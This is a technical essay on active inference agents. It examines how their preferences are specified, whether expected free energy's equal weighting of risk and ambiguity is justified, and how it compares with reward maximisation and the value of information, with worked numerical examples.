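State preferences suit a model whose states the designer wrote by hand, such as the squares of a grid. When a neural network learns the states, they are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, and one number may mix several features of the world. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) describes a workaround for MountainCar, a standard test in which a car has to get up a hill. The designer reserves the first number of the learned state for the car's position and sets its preferred value to the target position. The designer must repeat this for each new task, and it's unclear how to do it for PacMan when the agent sees only an image of the game and isn't given the ghosts' positions.

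A designer can also start from preferred observations and convert them into preferred states. The review describes robots that receive a preferred observation, infer the state that would produce it, and aim for that state. The designer doesn't have to specify the states by hand, but errors in the inference lead to errors in the goal.

Another common solution is to treat the reward as one more observation and have the agent prefer its highest value. The agent's preferences are then about a single number whose meaning is known, even if its learned states are hard to interpret. But someone has to design a reward that measures the right thing, and according to the review, this approach works well only in carefully engineered environments.

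An agent can also learn its preference distribution from an expert's behaviour, as in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021). Shin and colleagues connect this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

Agents can also learn preferences from their own experience. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2021) started agents with equal preferences for all outcomes in a game where a Frisbee is normally the prize and holes in the ice are the hazard. An agent's preference for an outcome grew as it encountered that outcome, and some agents came to seek the Frisbee and others the holes. This kind of learning may be a reasonable model of how a creature comes to like what it is used to, but it gives a designer no control over what the agent ends up preferring.

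*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) gives one agent both kinds of preference. Its observation preferences apply along the whole route, and a separate intended state sets where the route should end. The agent works backwards from the intended state, listing the states from which it can get there in one step, then in two, and so on until the list includes its present state. It then puts a high cost on any next state from which it could no longer arrive by the shortest route. The agent adds this cost to G as a separate term, so the two kinds of preference don't have to be combined in one distribution.

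The paper tests the method on the video game Pong, imitating an experiment in which neurons in a dish controlled the paddle. One simulated agent had no goal, but received random input whenever it missed the ball. It learned that misses led to unpredictable observations, so it avoided missing. It played fluently on a small 5 × 6 board but struggled on a harder 8 × 4 board. An agent whose intended states were those in which the paddle hits the ball mastered the harder board in less than three minutes of simulated play. The comparison shows the value of having a goal and planning backwards from it, but not that a goal about observations would have done worse. The paper also points out that the method needs precise beliefs about hidden states, which an agent lacks when it starts to learn.

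### Soft goals, hard goals and goal shaping

The shape of the preferences also matters, whether they are about states or observations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, with soft goals, which spread it over several. They also compared agents that had the same preferences at every step with agents that used what they call goal shaping, where each step has its own preference distribution to lead the agent along a route.

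The agents had to cross a 3 × 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right in four moves. They could see which square they were in but had to learn what their actions did. Six of the 256 possible plans reached the goal. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| | Hard goals | Soft goals |
|---|---|---|
| With goal shaping | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
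| Without goal shaping | Success dropped sharply around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes | Similar, with a deeper drop around episode 50 |

Without goal shaping, agents with soft goals spent 15% of their steps on the goal square and agents with hard goals spent 14.2%. The maximum was 20%, because agents could reach the goal only on the last of five steps. With ten agents of each kind, the 0.8-point difference is too small to show that soft goals are better.

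Agents without goal shaping went wrong because they sometimes gave a lower risk to plans that failed than to plans they knew would succeed. Suppose the preference is 0.99 for the goal, with the remaining 0.01 shared equally among the other eight squares. If the agent is certain that a step will put it on a particular one of those eight squares, the risk of that step is ln(1/0.00125) = 6.68 nats. If it has no idea where it will be, and so gives all nine squares equal probability, the risk is only 3.75 nats. A familiar route with three steps on the way and one at the goal has a total risk of 20.06 nats. A four-step plan that the agent has never tried, and whose results it cannot predict at all, has a total of 14.98.

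Goal shaping with hard goals removes the problem. Each square on the chosen route is the preferred square at the time the agent should be there, so following the route has a total risk of 0.04. Torresan and colleagues suggest that soft goals also help. Their soft goals gave more probability to squares closer to the goal, so an agent got some credit for approaching it.

The low risk of unfamiliar plans also has a benefit, because an agent that tries them learns where they lead. The agents without goal shaping eventually found all six routes, while those with it settled on one and learned less about the grid. Torresan and colleagues expect the agents without goal shaping to cope better if a route is blocked, but they did not test this. Their experiment also could not compare the two versions of risk, because the agent always sees its own square, which makes states and observations the same.

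## Why add risk and ambiguity, and is the sum justified?

Whether an agent's preferences are about smells or about freshness, its G treats a nat of ambiguity as exactly as bad as a nat of risk. The definitions of the two terms don't require this. To see what is at stake, put a weight w on the information gain:

G_w = −(pragmatic value) − w × (information gain).

At w = 1 this is the ordinary G, and at w = 0 the agent counts only reward. In terms of risk and ambiguity, the same score is

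G_w = risk + w × ambiguity + (1 − w) × H[q(o|plan)].

If risk and ambiguity are weighted unequally, the score contains a third term besides information gain and expected log preference: the entropy of the predicted observations. Justifying the equally weighted sum therefore means explaining why a nat of information should be worth exactly as much as a nat of log preference.

A weight of 1 means little until the scale of the preferences is fixed, because flatter preferences make information count for more, just as a larger w does. If the preferences come from a reward divided by a temperature τ, an agent with τ, w and the choice precision γ all equal to 1 makes the same choices as one with γ = 2, τ = 2 and w = ½. An observer who knows the rewards and choices therefore can't infer w without a separate measure of preference sharpness or choice precision.

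### How the formula got its present wording

An early version of the theory, from 2013, scored plans by risk alone. In 2015, Friston's group published its T-maze simulations and presented the score as a quality to maximise, made up of extrinsic (pragmatic) value and epistemic value (information gain). This looks like a reward with a bonus for exploring. Engineers had often built such bonuses by hand, and supporters of the theory saw it as an advantage that this one came out of the formula.

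Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, give both wordings and use Bayes' rule to turn one into the other. They explain the first by comparing the brain to a scientist who runs experiments, and to a "crooked scientist" who designs them to confirm existing preferences. They connect the second to risk and ambiguity in behavioural economics. The terms match only loosely, because the ambiguity in G comes from odds that the agent knows, such as the four-in-ten chance that cold sour milk smells fine.

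The newer wording, risk plus ambiguity, makes the sum look like a single quantity because the two terms resemble those of variational free energy, whereas reward plus curiosity looks like two motives added together. But the arithmetic is the same under both wordings, so the resemblance doesn't justify the sum unless someone can derive G from variational free energy.

### Must an agent expect to minimise free energy?

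The original justification is a proof by contradiction, which Parr and Friston summarise:

1. A creature minimises free energy both when it perceives and when it acts.
2. Its actions follow from its beliefs about what it will do, so it needs prior beliefs about its own plans.
3. Suppose it did not expect to choose plans that minimise free energy. It would then infer, and carry out, plans that don't minimise it.
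4. It would therefore not be a creature that minimises free energy, which contradicts the first step.

The creature must then expect to choose plans that minimise free energy. Since it doesn't yet know what it will observe under each plan, it has to minimise expected free energy.

Much of the argument depends on its second step. The contradiction arises only if an agent's actions come from beliefs about its own actions, and active inference assumes this from the start. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near its target temperature without believing that it will.

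The bigger gap is in the conclusion. The proof shows at most that the creature expects to minimise some free energy of the future. It doesn't determine the formula for that free energy, so it doesn't settle whether information gain should lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged.

Parr and Friston's own calculation shows that ordinary variational free energy does little to distinguish between plans. Before any observation arrives, it consists, for each plan, only of a divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states its transition probabilities imply. On the first night, the owner of the milk is sure that it is fresh and predicts tomorrow's state from those same probabilities. The divergence is therefore zero for both the fridge and the counter, and both plans get the same probability. Parr and Friston call this kind of result "unsatisfying", because the agent knows that observations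 will come. They replace it with a rule that multiplies each plan's prior probability by exp(−G), which they introduce as a definition and motivate with the proof by contradiction. This rule brings both preferences and the value of information into the theory.

Parr and Friston also propose an alternative, the generalised free energy, which treats future observations as hidden states that the agent can have beliefs about. The preferences become part of the generative model, and the same score for plans then follows, they write, "for free".

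The value of information arises because their formula averages over observations and states jointly but measures the entropy of each separately, as if the two were independent. The separate entropies add up to more than the joint entropy, and the difference is exactly the information gain. Using the joint entropy instead would make the score equal to the negative pragmatic value, which would raise it from 0.43 to 0.49 nats for the fridge. So the generalised free energy rewards information because of how it approximates the agent's beliefs, and a more exact version would not.

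### The free energy of the future

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked what variational free energy becomes if one changes only the time of the observation, from now to later. Variational free energy compares the beliefs that an agent holds after an observation with its model. Let C(o, s) be the preferred probability of an observation and a state together, and let E stand for the average over the pairs that the agent predicts under a plan. Their "free energy of the future" is

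FEF = E[ln q(s|o) − ln C(o, s)],

while the expected free energy is

G = E[ln q(s|plan) − ln C(o, s)].

The two formulas differ only in the first term. FEF has the beliefs after the observation, and G has the beliefs before it. Subtracting one from the other gives

FEF − G = E[ln q(s|o) − ln q(s|plan)] = information gain.

So G is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that G rewards exploration because of how Friston's group defined it, and that a drive to explore doesn't follow from minimising free energy into the future.

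They add that G isn't an upper bound on surprise, whereas variational free energy is. FEF is an upper bound on the surprise that the agent expects under its preferences, but G is normally a lower bound. For the fridge, the expected surprise is 0.49 nats and G is 0.43. For the counter, the figures are 1.38 and 1.26. An agent can lower its G by gaining information without getting any more of what it prefers, so minimising G may widen the gap between G and the expected surprise.

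Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that FEF penalises information. They split it, like variational free energy, into complexity minus accuracy:

FEF = information gain − E[ln C(o|s)].

The information gain now has a plus sign, so an agent that minimises this cost "tries to maximize its reward while trying to explore as little as possible".

This part of the objection is too strong. C(o|s) is the probability of an observation in a given state under a model biased towards the agent's preferences. If that model combines C(o) with the agent's exact beliefs after each observation, the accuracy term also contains the information gain, and the two information gain terms cancel. This leaves only the negative pragmatic value, as a formula in their own appendix shows, so the agent is indifferent to information. Information gain is penalised only if one leaves the preferences out. The agent's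 expected free energy under its ordinary model is then the entropy of the observations it predicts, which equals ambiguity plus information gain. An agent that minimised this entropy would stay in the dark room.

The rest of the objection holds in both cases, because neither version gives information a positive value. Millidge and colleagues also examined earlier attempts to derive G as an upper bound on expected surprise. One starts from the agent's beliefs before the observation and produces the right expression inside the average, but it averages as if observations and states were independent. Another, from Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis, requires the beliefs before and after the observation to be the same. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, which removes the term the derivation was meant to explain.

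Millidge and colleagues don't object to using G in practice. An agent that explores early may get more reward later, and the information gain shrinks as it learns, so G ends up close to the expected surprise. But engineers use the same argument to defend hand-made exploration bonuses, so it doesn't distinguish G from them.

They suspect that a principled account of exploration needs a model in which time steps are connected and the agent expects to use what it learns. The contingent plans in the T-maze fit this idea, since a mouse that counted only reward would still visit the cue if it could foresee using it. In such an account, information is worth whatever it adds to later reward, rather than having a fixed weight of 1, and it is worth nothing if the agent can't act on it.

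Sebastian Gottwald and Daniel Braun made a related criticism in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020). They argue that models of intelligent behaviour use the term "free energy" for two different things. One comes from the principle of maximum entropy and weighs what an agent stands to gain against uncertainty, or against limits on how much information it can process. The other, which they associate with active inference, measures how far an agent's beliefs and plans deviate from a reference model. The weight this second kind gives to information depends on what the modeller puts into the reference model, so calling it "free energy" isn't enough to determine how much an agent should value information.

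### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement for G. They start from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts match what it wants, and they measure the mismatch for observations and states together:

FEEF = E[ln q(o, s|plan) − ln C(o, s)].

Under the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), the agent keeps two models, an accurate one for predictions and a biased one for preferences. This avoids the puzzle of how an agent with only a biased model could predict anything correctly. Unlike G, FEEF becomes variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so the agent can use one formula for both perceiving and planning.

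They split their formula into two terms:

FEEF = E[KL[P(o|s) ‖ C(o)]] − information gain.

The second term is the same as in G, so they expect the same exploratory behaviour. They also note that FEEF equals G minus the ambiguity, and describe this difference as a further drive to explore.

But G minus ambiguity is risk. FEEF is the divergence between predicted and preferred pairs, which equals either risk over observations or risk over states, depending on how one builds the preferred pairs. The forager with a preference of 0.8 for food shows how the three costs differ:

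| Cost, in nats | Patch 1 (food half the time, informative) | Patch 2 (food 80% of the time, uninformative) | Better patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEF, or negative pragmatic value | 0.92 | 0.50 | Patch 2 |
| G, or risk plus ambiguity | 0.22 | 0.50 | Patch 1 |
| FEEF, or risk alone | 0.22 | 0 | Patch 2 |

Only the agent that minimises G goes where it can learn something. The difference is more serious for the screen of random static. An agent that minimised FEEF would watch it, because risk alone favours it by a wide margin. Millidge and colleagues' FEEF has a clearer derivation than G, but it loses the ambiguity term, which makes an agent avoid noise.

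### A derivation from physics

Supporters of the theory have also started by describing the agent and its surroundings as a physical system and asking how such a system must behave, rather than what an agent ought to minimise. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) begins with an equation in which states change through a regular flow plus random fluctuations. It divides the states into external, sensory, active and internal ones, and groups the last two as autonomous. It then assigns a probability to each path, the history that states follow over a period of time, which physicists call the path integral formulation.

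The derivation also assumes that the agent is precise. Friston and colleagues call something precise if its own random fluctuations are vanishingly small, so that it responds predictably to its surroundings. They count people as precise, and answer the objection that neurons are noisy by arguing that the average activity of thousands of neurons is hardly noisy at all.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* gives a short version of the derivation. Let a be a future course of action, s a path of external states and o a path of observations. All probabilities are conditional on the past.

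1. The surprise of a course of action, −ln P(a), is a single number. Averaging it over the paths that could follow from a doesn't change it.
2. P(a) equals P(s, o, a)/P(s, o|a), so −ln P(a) = E[ln P(s, o|a) − ln P(s, o, a)].
3. Splitting both probabilities gives −ln P(a) = E[ln P(o|s, a) + ln P(s|a) − ln P(a|s, o) − ln P(s, o)].
4. For a precise agent, the external path determines both the observations and the actions. P(o|s, a) and P(a|s, o) are then 1, their logarithms are zero, and −ln P(a) = E[ln P(s|a) − ln P(s, o)].

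The last expression has the form of G, with P(s, o|a) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o) as its preferences. Writing P(s, o) as P(s) P(o|s) turns the expression into risk over states plus ambiguity. The agent takes each course of action with probability exp(−G). No one seems to have chosen the equal weights on risk and ambiguity.

Yet the assumption in step 4 also removes the ambiguity. If the external path determines the observations, P(o|s) is 1 as well, and its entropy is zero. The derivation then gives exp(−risk). This result would be just as correct with a weight of 10 or zero on the ambiguity.

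Friston and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, in which external and autonomous paths together determine the sensory paths. The ambiguity can then be nonzero, but it consists only of uncertainty about what the agent itself will do, given the external path. Unreliable sensors, the source of ambiguity in examples like the smell of the milk, still contribute nothing.

If the sensors are unreliable, step 3 remains true, since it holds for any system. Suppose, as in the usual models, that observations depend only on the state. Then P(o|s, a) equals P(o|s), and the ambiguity cancels:

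−ln P(a) = KL[P(s|a) ‖ P(s)] + E[−ln P(a|s, o)].

Suppose an owner puts fresh milk in the fridge on half of all nights and leaves it on the counter on the others. Over many nights the milk is fresh on 60% of mornings, and this figure replaces the preferences. For the fridge, the first term is 0.23 nats and the second is 0.47, which add up to 0.69, or −ln 0.5. The fridge's ambiguity of 0.36 nats doesn't appear in the sum.

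*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* distinguishes external states from the agent's own representation of them, which is usually coarser. The proof holds only for states detailed enough to determine what the agent does, so it does not cover ambiguity defined over a coarser representation, with states such as fresh and sour. With coarse states, the two terms that vanished in step 4 come back, and G is exact only if they cancel. They do not cancel for the fridge, where they are 0.36 and 0.47 nats.

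The derivation also uses the word "preferences" in an unusual way. P(s, o) is the probability of each path, averaged over everything the agent might do, and the paper interprets it as what the agent prefers. By this definition, an owner who always left the milk on the counter would prefer it to be fresh on only three mornings in ten. The paper claims that any reinforcement learning agent that meets its assumptions behaves like some active inference agent. This is true, but only because the preferences come from the behaviour itself, so an engineer can't use the result to decide how much an agent should explore. Friston and colleagues concede that the free energy principle in general is almost tautological, and compare it to the principle of least action, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball.

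### Writing the value of information into the model

In 2025 and 2026, researchers took G as given and looked for a way to obtain it through ordinary inference. Earlier researchers had changed the objective, subtracting the information gain from free energy whenever the agent reasoned about the future, so the agent had one objective for the past and another for the future. Nuijten and colleagues wanted a single objective, so they instead added to the model the epistemic priors that the T-maze and Reactivity Maze agents used.

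Each of these priors is the exponential of the negative of one term that G contains and ordinary variational free energy lacks. The proof that they recover G makes one assumption about the agent's beliefs, that a plan affects observations and parameters only through the states. The result is exact, but it reproduces the equal weighting without deriving it, because Nuijten and colleagues constructed the priors to give this decomposition, as they say openly. Raising the factor for ambiguity to the tenth power would make ambiguity count ten times as much. The proof would go through in the same way, and the theory of inference doesn't rule out the change. With that factor, the owner who wants fresh milk would leave it on the counter with vanilla, because that plan's score of 3.49 nats is lower than the fridge's 3.62.

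The priors are also unusual because they depend on the agent's beliefs. A prior normally states what an agent assumes before it starts to reason. Here, the factor for a plan depends on how uncertain the agent is about where the plan leads, and that can change as the agent works out its beliefs. The agent therefore has to find beliefs that are optimal under priors that those same beliefs produce. Nuijten and colleagues report that standard optimisation converged reliably in all three of their test environments, but the proof doesn't guarantee convergence elsewhere.

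The construction is useful in practice because general methods for approximate inference can replace the search program. It also shows that planning with G is compatible with the claim that organisms only ever minimise variational free energy, provided that they have these priors. It does not explain why an organism would have them, which is the original question in another form.

### Information as a constraint

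Kouw objects to putting the drive for information into the model, arguing that an agent's desired outcomes are not prior knowledge. His 2026 derivation leaves the model unchanged and adds a requirement.

Kouw starts with a free energy for the whole planning problem, including beliefs about future observations, and fixes those beliefs to what the agent's model predicts. All the terms for states and observations, including ambiguity, then cancel, leaving only the negative pragmatic value and a term for the prior probabilities of the plans. This result agrees with the simplified form of Millidge and colleagues' free energy of the future. Kouw's formula lacks the entropy that would make the remaining term a risk, although he writes that only risk survives.

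Kouw then requires the agent to gain, on average over its plans, at least as much information as the entropy of its preference distribution. Minimising the free energy under this constraint gives

P(plan) ∝ prior probability × exp(pragmatic value + w × information gain).

The weight w is a multiplier, which measures how strongly a constraint affects the solution. The agent calculates w, which is zero if the agent would gain enough information without the constraint. If it wouldn't, but some mixture of plans could, w takes the one positive value that just meets the requirement. If no mixture of plans can meet it, w grows without limit, and Kouw's program caps it at 1,000. When w equals 1, the formula gives the same probabilities as G.

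The forager's two patches show how often that happens. The table assumes equal prior probabilities for the patches and a choice precision of 1:

| Preference for food | Information required, in nats | Weight w | Probability of patch 1 | Probability of patch 1 under G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | At the cap of 1,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 72% | 57% |
| 0.88 | 0.37 | 1.03 | 53% | 52% |
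| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 | 20% | 34% |

The weight is close to 1 only when the preference for food is about 0.88. Kouw's derivation includes G as one case among many, and nothing in it favours that case. It also makes preference sharpness matter more than it does under G. A forager with weak preferences explores more than it would under G, and one with very strong preferences places no value on information.

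The result depends heavily on the size of the requirement, which Kouw justifies but does not derive. He reasons that outcomes should be as informative as the agent's preferences require. But the entropy of a preference distribution also grows with every kind of observation that the agent has no preferences about. In his grid with a cue at the end of a corridor, the agent observed its position, its heading, the cue and the reward, and had flat preferences about everything except the reward. No plan could supply the required information, so the weight went to the cap. When Kouw based the requirement on the reward alone and varied it, the weight ran from zero, through 1, up to the cap, and the agent went from gambling on a goal to visiting the cue in every trial.

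## How does this differ from maximising expected reward?

An agent maximises expected reward if it gives information zero weight. With the weight of 1 that G uses, it may turn down a guaranteed meal for a chance of the same meal. The risk term causes this, because a plan can deliver more of what the agent wants and still match its preference distribution less well.

### A certain meal or an 80% chance of one

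Suppose that one bush always has food and another has food on 80% of visits, and that the forager sees immediately whether it has found any. The outcome is then the state of the world, so ambiguity is zero and G is just the risk. If the forager's preference for food is 0.8, the certain bush has a risk of 0.223 nats, the same as for certain food at patch 2. The other bush has a risk of zero because its outcomes match the preferences, so the forager favours it.

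A reward maximiser would choose the certain bush however slightly it preferred food to no food. The forager does so only if its preference c is high enough. The certain bush costs −ln c, and the gamble costs 0.8 ln(0.8/c) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1−c)). The two are equal when

0.2 ln(c/(1−c)) = 0.500,

which gives odds of about 12.2 to 1 and a preference of about 0.924.

| Preference for food | G of certain food | G of an 80% chance of food |
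|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 0.924 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.429 |

Sharper preferences shrink this effect but don't remove it. For any preference below 1, a gamble that yields food with exactly that probability has zero risk, while certain food has some. At a preference of 0.99, the forager would rather have a 99% chance of food than certain food.

This happens because risk includes a credit for unpredictable outcomes. The forager learns something when it sees what it got, and G includes this as information gain, but the forager has no use for the information.

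Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that in some environments an agent with this drive keeps losing reward at a constant rate however much experience it has, even if it knows the true transition probabilities and rewards. A forager that took the 80% gamble every time would lose a fifth of a meal per visit on average, or about 200 meals over 1,000 visits.

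### KL control

Control engineers minimise a quantity of the same form as risk in a method called KL control. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, start from a system's free dynamics, the probabilities of what it would do if nobody controlled it. The controller minimises the expected cost of the states it visits plus the divergence of the controlled behaviour from the free dynamics. This sum equals the divergence KL[p ‖ ψ], where p is the controlled behaviour and ψ is the free probability of each outcome multiplied by exp(−cost). The best behaviour is ψ, rescaled so that it sums to one.

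Suppose a forager that wandered freely would find food half the time, and that going without food carries a penalty of ln 4, or 1.386. Then ψ is 0.5 for food and 0.5 × ¼ = 0.125 for no food, which rescales to 0.8 and 0.2. At these probabilities the expected penalty is 0.193 for control and 0.277 for hunger, a total of 0.470. Making food certain would remove the hunger penalty but raise the control penalty to ln 2, or 0.693. The total would be 0.223 higher, the same difference as between the two bushes.

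*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains why engineers penalise control in these problems. The controller can choose the probabilities of the next state directly, so without a penalty it would put all the probability on the lowest-cost state. The penalty can also correspond to real effort. Kappen and colleagues show that, for a system with continuous random noise, the divergence equals a cost that grows with the square of the controlling force.

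Active inference penalises certainty whether or not it is hard to achieve. In the bush example, it penalises the certain food even though both bushes are equally easy to reach.

Sajid and colleagues show that several older theories are special cases of G. Without ambiguity, G reduces to KL control; without information gain, to expected utility; and without preferences, to optimal Bayesian design, the theory of choosing experiments for the information they provide.

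Matching a distribution does no harm when several plans are equally good. Kappen and colleagues had a program move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring of four places, one block at a time. Its solution moved the first block left or right with equal probability, since both directions worked. A reward maximiser would be indifferent between them.

### When the two aims coincide

Write the preference distribution as C(o) ∝ exp(β R(o)), where R is the reward and β is the preference sharpness. If food has a reward of 1 and no food a reward of 0, β is ln(c/(1−c)), so a preference of 0.8 for food means a sharpness of 1.39. Dividing G by β gives

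G/β = −(expected reward) − (1/β) × (information gain) + a constant.

Information gain in one step can never exceed ln N, where N is the number of possible observations. A plan therefore has a lower G than another if its expected reward is higher by more than ln N/β for each step planned. With a finite list of plans, a finite sharpness β is enough for reward to decide the ranking, but it may need to be high. For example, an agent chooses certain food over a 99% chance of food only if its sharpness is above 5.6, which is equivalent to a preference for food above 0.996.

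*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves what happens as the sharpness grows without limit. The proofs assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward of each state, infers the hidden states exactly, and plans over a finite number of steps. Under these conditions:

- The fixed plan with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward of all fixed plans.
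- An agent that scores fixed plans takes the best possible action when it plans one step ahead, but may not when it plans further.
- An agent that uses sophisticated inference, which lets later actions depend on what it observes, takes the best possible action over any finite number of steps.

The best fixed plan can be worse than the best contingent plan. Suppose one door leads to food 60% of the time. Another leads at random to one of two rooms, with food on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the forager can see which room it is in. A contingent plan always finds food behind the second door, but a fixed plan must choose left or right in advance, so it finds food there only half the time. A forager that scores fixed plans therefore takes the first door, even in the limit of extremely sharp preferences. Sophisticated inference solves this because in this limit it becomes backward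 induction, a standard method that finds the best action for every situation at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the present.

The proofs determine which plans are best at each finite sharpness, then take the limit as the sharpness grows. At infinite sharpness, every plan that might miss the best outcome would have infinite risk.

In the limit, the agent gives up no reward for information or variety. These matter only when plans have equal expected reward, in which case the agent picks the plan that maximises the unpredictability of future states minus the ambiguity of its observations. So the proofs show that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation, but only for agents in which the distinctive parts of G only break ties.

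### What information is worth to a reward maximiser

A reward maximiser with good foresight also seeks information, as the mouse in the T-maze showed, but only to gain more reward. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the reward a decision-maker would give up to resolve an uncertainty. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, extends the idea to partly reliable observations. The value of such an observation is the expected reward when the agent can observe before choosing, minus the expected reward when it can't.

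Suppose the owner of some cold milk thinks that it is fresh with probability 0.6, and can drink it or pour it away. Drinking fresh milk has a reward of 1 and pouring milk away has a reward of 0. The value of a sniff, or of a strip that turns red whenever the milk is sour, depends on how bad it is to drink sour milk:

| Reward for drinking sour milk | Best choice without checking | Value of a sniff | Value of the strip |
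|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Pour it away | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | Drink it | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| −0.2 | Drink it | 0 | 0.08 |

The information gain is the same in every row, 0.15 nats for the sniff and 0.67 for the strip. In the last row, the sniff has no value because the owner would drink the milk even if it smelled off.

The value of information is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it sees, but it can be zero even when the information gain is large. A reward maximiser would give up nothing to learn which of two pictures is inside a closed box if it could do nothing with the answer. An agent that minimises G with a preference of 0.8 for food would give up half a meal to find out.

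### Wei's comparison

Wei takes G as given and asks how much reward an agent loses by minimising it. The analysis treats the agent's belief as if it were the state of the world, and uses the negative of G at the next step as the reward for an action. The planners that Wei discusses differ in whether their reward includes information gain, and in whether they foresee updating their beliefs or, like an agent that scores fixed plans, look ahead as though they would never observe anything:

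| Planner | Gets credit for information | Foresees updating its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive planner | No | No |
| Minimises G over fixed plans | Yes | No |
| Ideal reward maximiser | No | Yes |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes |

All four update their beliefs when observations actually arrive.

Wei proves that the future reward the naive planner overlooks at each step, because it doesn't foresee the next update, lies between zero and a ceiling proportional to the square root of the information gain. Foreseeing an observation can therefore be worth a lot only if the observation carries a lot of information, which is the reason to hope that a credit for information can stand in for foresight. But the sniff example shows that the actual value can be anywhere below the ceiling.

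Wei's main theorem limits how much reward each planner can lose relative to the ideal reward maximiser. Let d be the discount factor, which makes each step's reward count for slightly less than the step before. Let M be the largest reward in one step, and I the average information gain per step for the ideal reward maximiser. The theorem says that

loss of the naive planner ≤ A + k × [dM/(1−d)] × I

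loss of the G-minimising planner ≤ A + k × [dM/(1−d) − 1] × I.

Here A allows for how poorly the ideal agent's actions score by the planner's own standards. The factor k grows with the planning horizon and with how far the planner's experience can differ from the ideal agent's. The limits differ only by the −1, which comes from the credit for information.

The improvement is modest. With a discount factor of 0.95, the credit lowers the information-dependent part of the limit by about 5% if the largest reward is 1, and by about 1% if it is 5. Both limits are worst cases, so a lower one doesn't prove that the G-minimising planner loses less in any particular environment.

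The theorem makes three demanding assumptions. Preferences must be sharp enough that an observation adds more to expected reward than it uses up in information gain. The ideal agent's actions must score no worse by the G-minimising planner's criterion than by the naive planner's, so the proof assumes part of the similarity it ought to establish. And every step must yield at least 2 nats of information, as much as picking out one of about seven equally likely possibilities, whereas a whole trial in the T-maze offers only 0.69 nats. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and expects the planners to behave almost alike in the many environments where the hidden state soon becomes clear.

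Wei also points out that the information gain term, which rewards information directly, can make an agent prefer to remain uncertain. For an ideal reward maximiser, by contrast, being more certain is worth at least as much on average as being less certain, because certainty leads to better choices.

### When the credit for information helps and when it distracts

A nat of information is worth 1/β units of reward. Wei also derives this weight, and concludes that sensible behaviour depends on setting the sharpness β so that information doesn't outweigh reward. Even seemingly extreme preferences give information a noticeable weight, because the sharpness is only the logarithm of the odds. A nat is worth 0.72 meals at a preference of 0.8 for food, 0.22 at 0.99 and 0.14 at 0.999.

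The real value of information depends on how long the agent will be able to use it. Take the forager with two patches, and suppose that patch 1 either always holds food or never does. Trying it first costs 0.3 meals on average. Knowing the answer is then worth 0.1 meals on every later visit, because the forager can expect 0.9 meals per visit instead of 0.8. A forager that minimises G one visit at a time gives the answer a fixed credit instead:

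| Later visits | What the answer is really worth, in meals | Credit at a preference of 0.8 | Credit at a preference of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The forager with a preference of 0.8 always tries patch 1. This is a good decision if it has more than three later visits, but loses it 0.3 meals if it has none. The forager with a preference of 0.99 never tries patch 1, and with 100 later visits it misses 9.7 meals. So a credit for information helps a planner that can't look far ahead, provided the size of the credit roughly matches the time left to use the information.

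A planner with full foresight doesn't need a separate information term. Its expected reward already includes the benefit of useful information, so adding the term counts that benefit twice. Wei notes that sophisticated inference would match the ideal reward maximiser if it left the term out. But when the agent can look only a few steps ahead, the term may still help by accounting for what lies beyond those steps.

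The right weight also changes as the agent learns. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose which input to test on an unknown function, scoring each test by w × (information gain) − (expected cost). The paper proves that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth if w is always at least as large as the smallest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available tests. For example, if every test has an expected cost of at least 0.3 for each 0.1 nats of information gain, this condition requires w to be at least 3. The proof also assumes, among other conditions, that the tests can distinguish the rival hypotheses.

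The same condition on w also limits the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best input. But the limit rises with the largest w used, so too much curiosity weakens the guarantee. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes a practical schedule that raises w when useful information is scarce relative to its cost and lowers it as the agent becomes less uncertain.

Kandemir and Çelikok show why giving novelty a constant weight fails. After 100 tries of an option that gives a reward half the time, the typical error in the estimated frequency is about 0.05 and the novelty of another try is about 0.005 nats. After 10,000 tries, the error is ten times smaller but the novelty is a hundred times smaller, so the agent's incentive to keep checking fades much faster than its need to check. In one of their environments, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action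 has at least a 1 in 24 chance of having an unlucky early run with the better option and never returning to it.

The remedy is to use the square root of the novelty, multiplied by the range of possible future rewards and a factor for confidence. The agent's average loss per step then falls towards zero. But for an agent with one fixed reward function, this method's guarantee is no better than that of methods that count how often the agent has tried each action.

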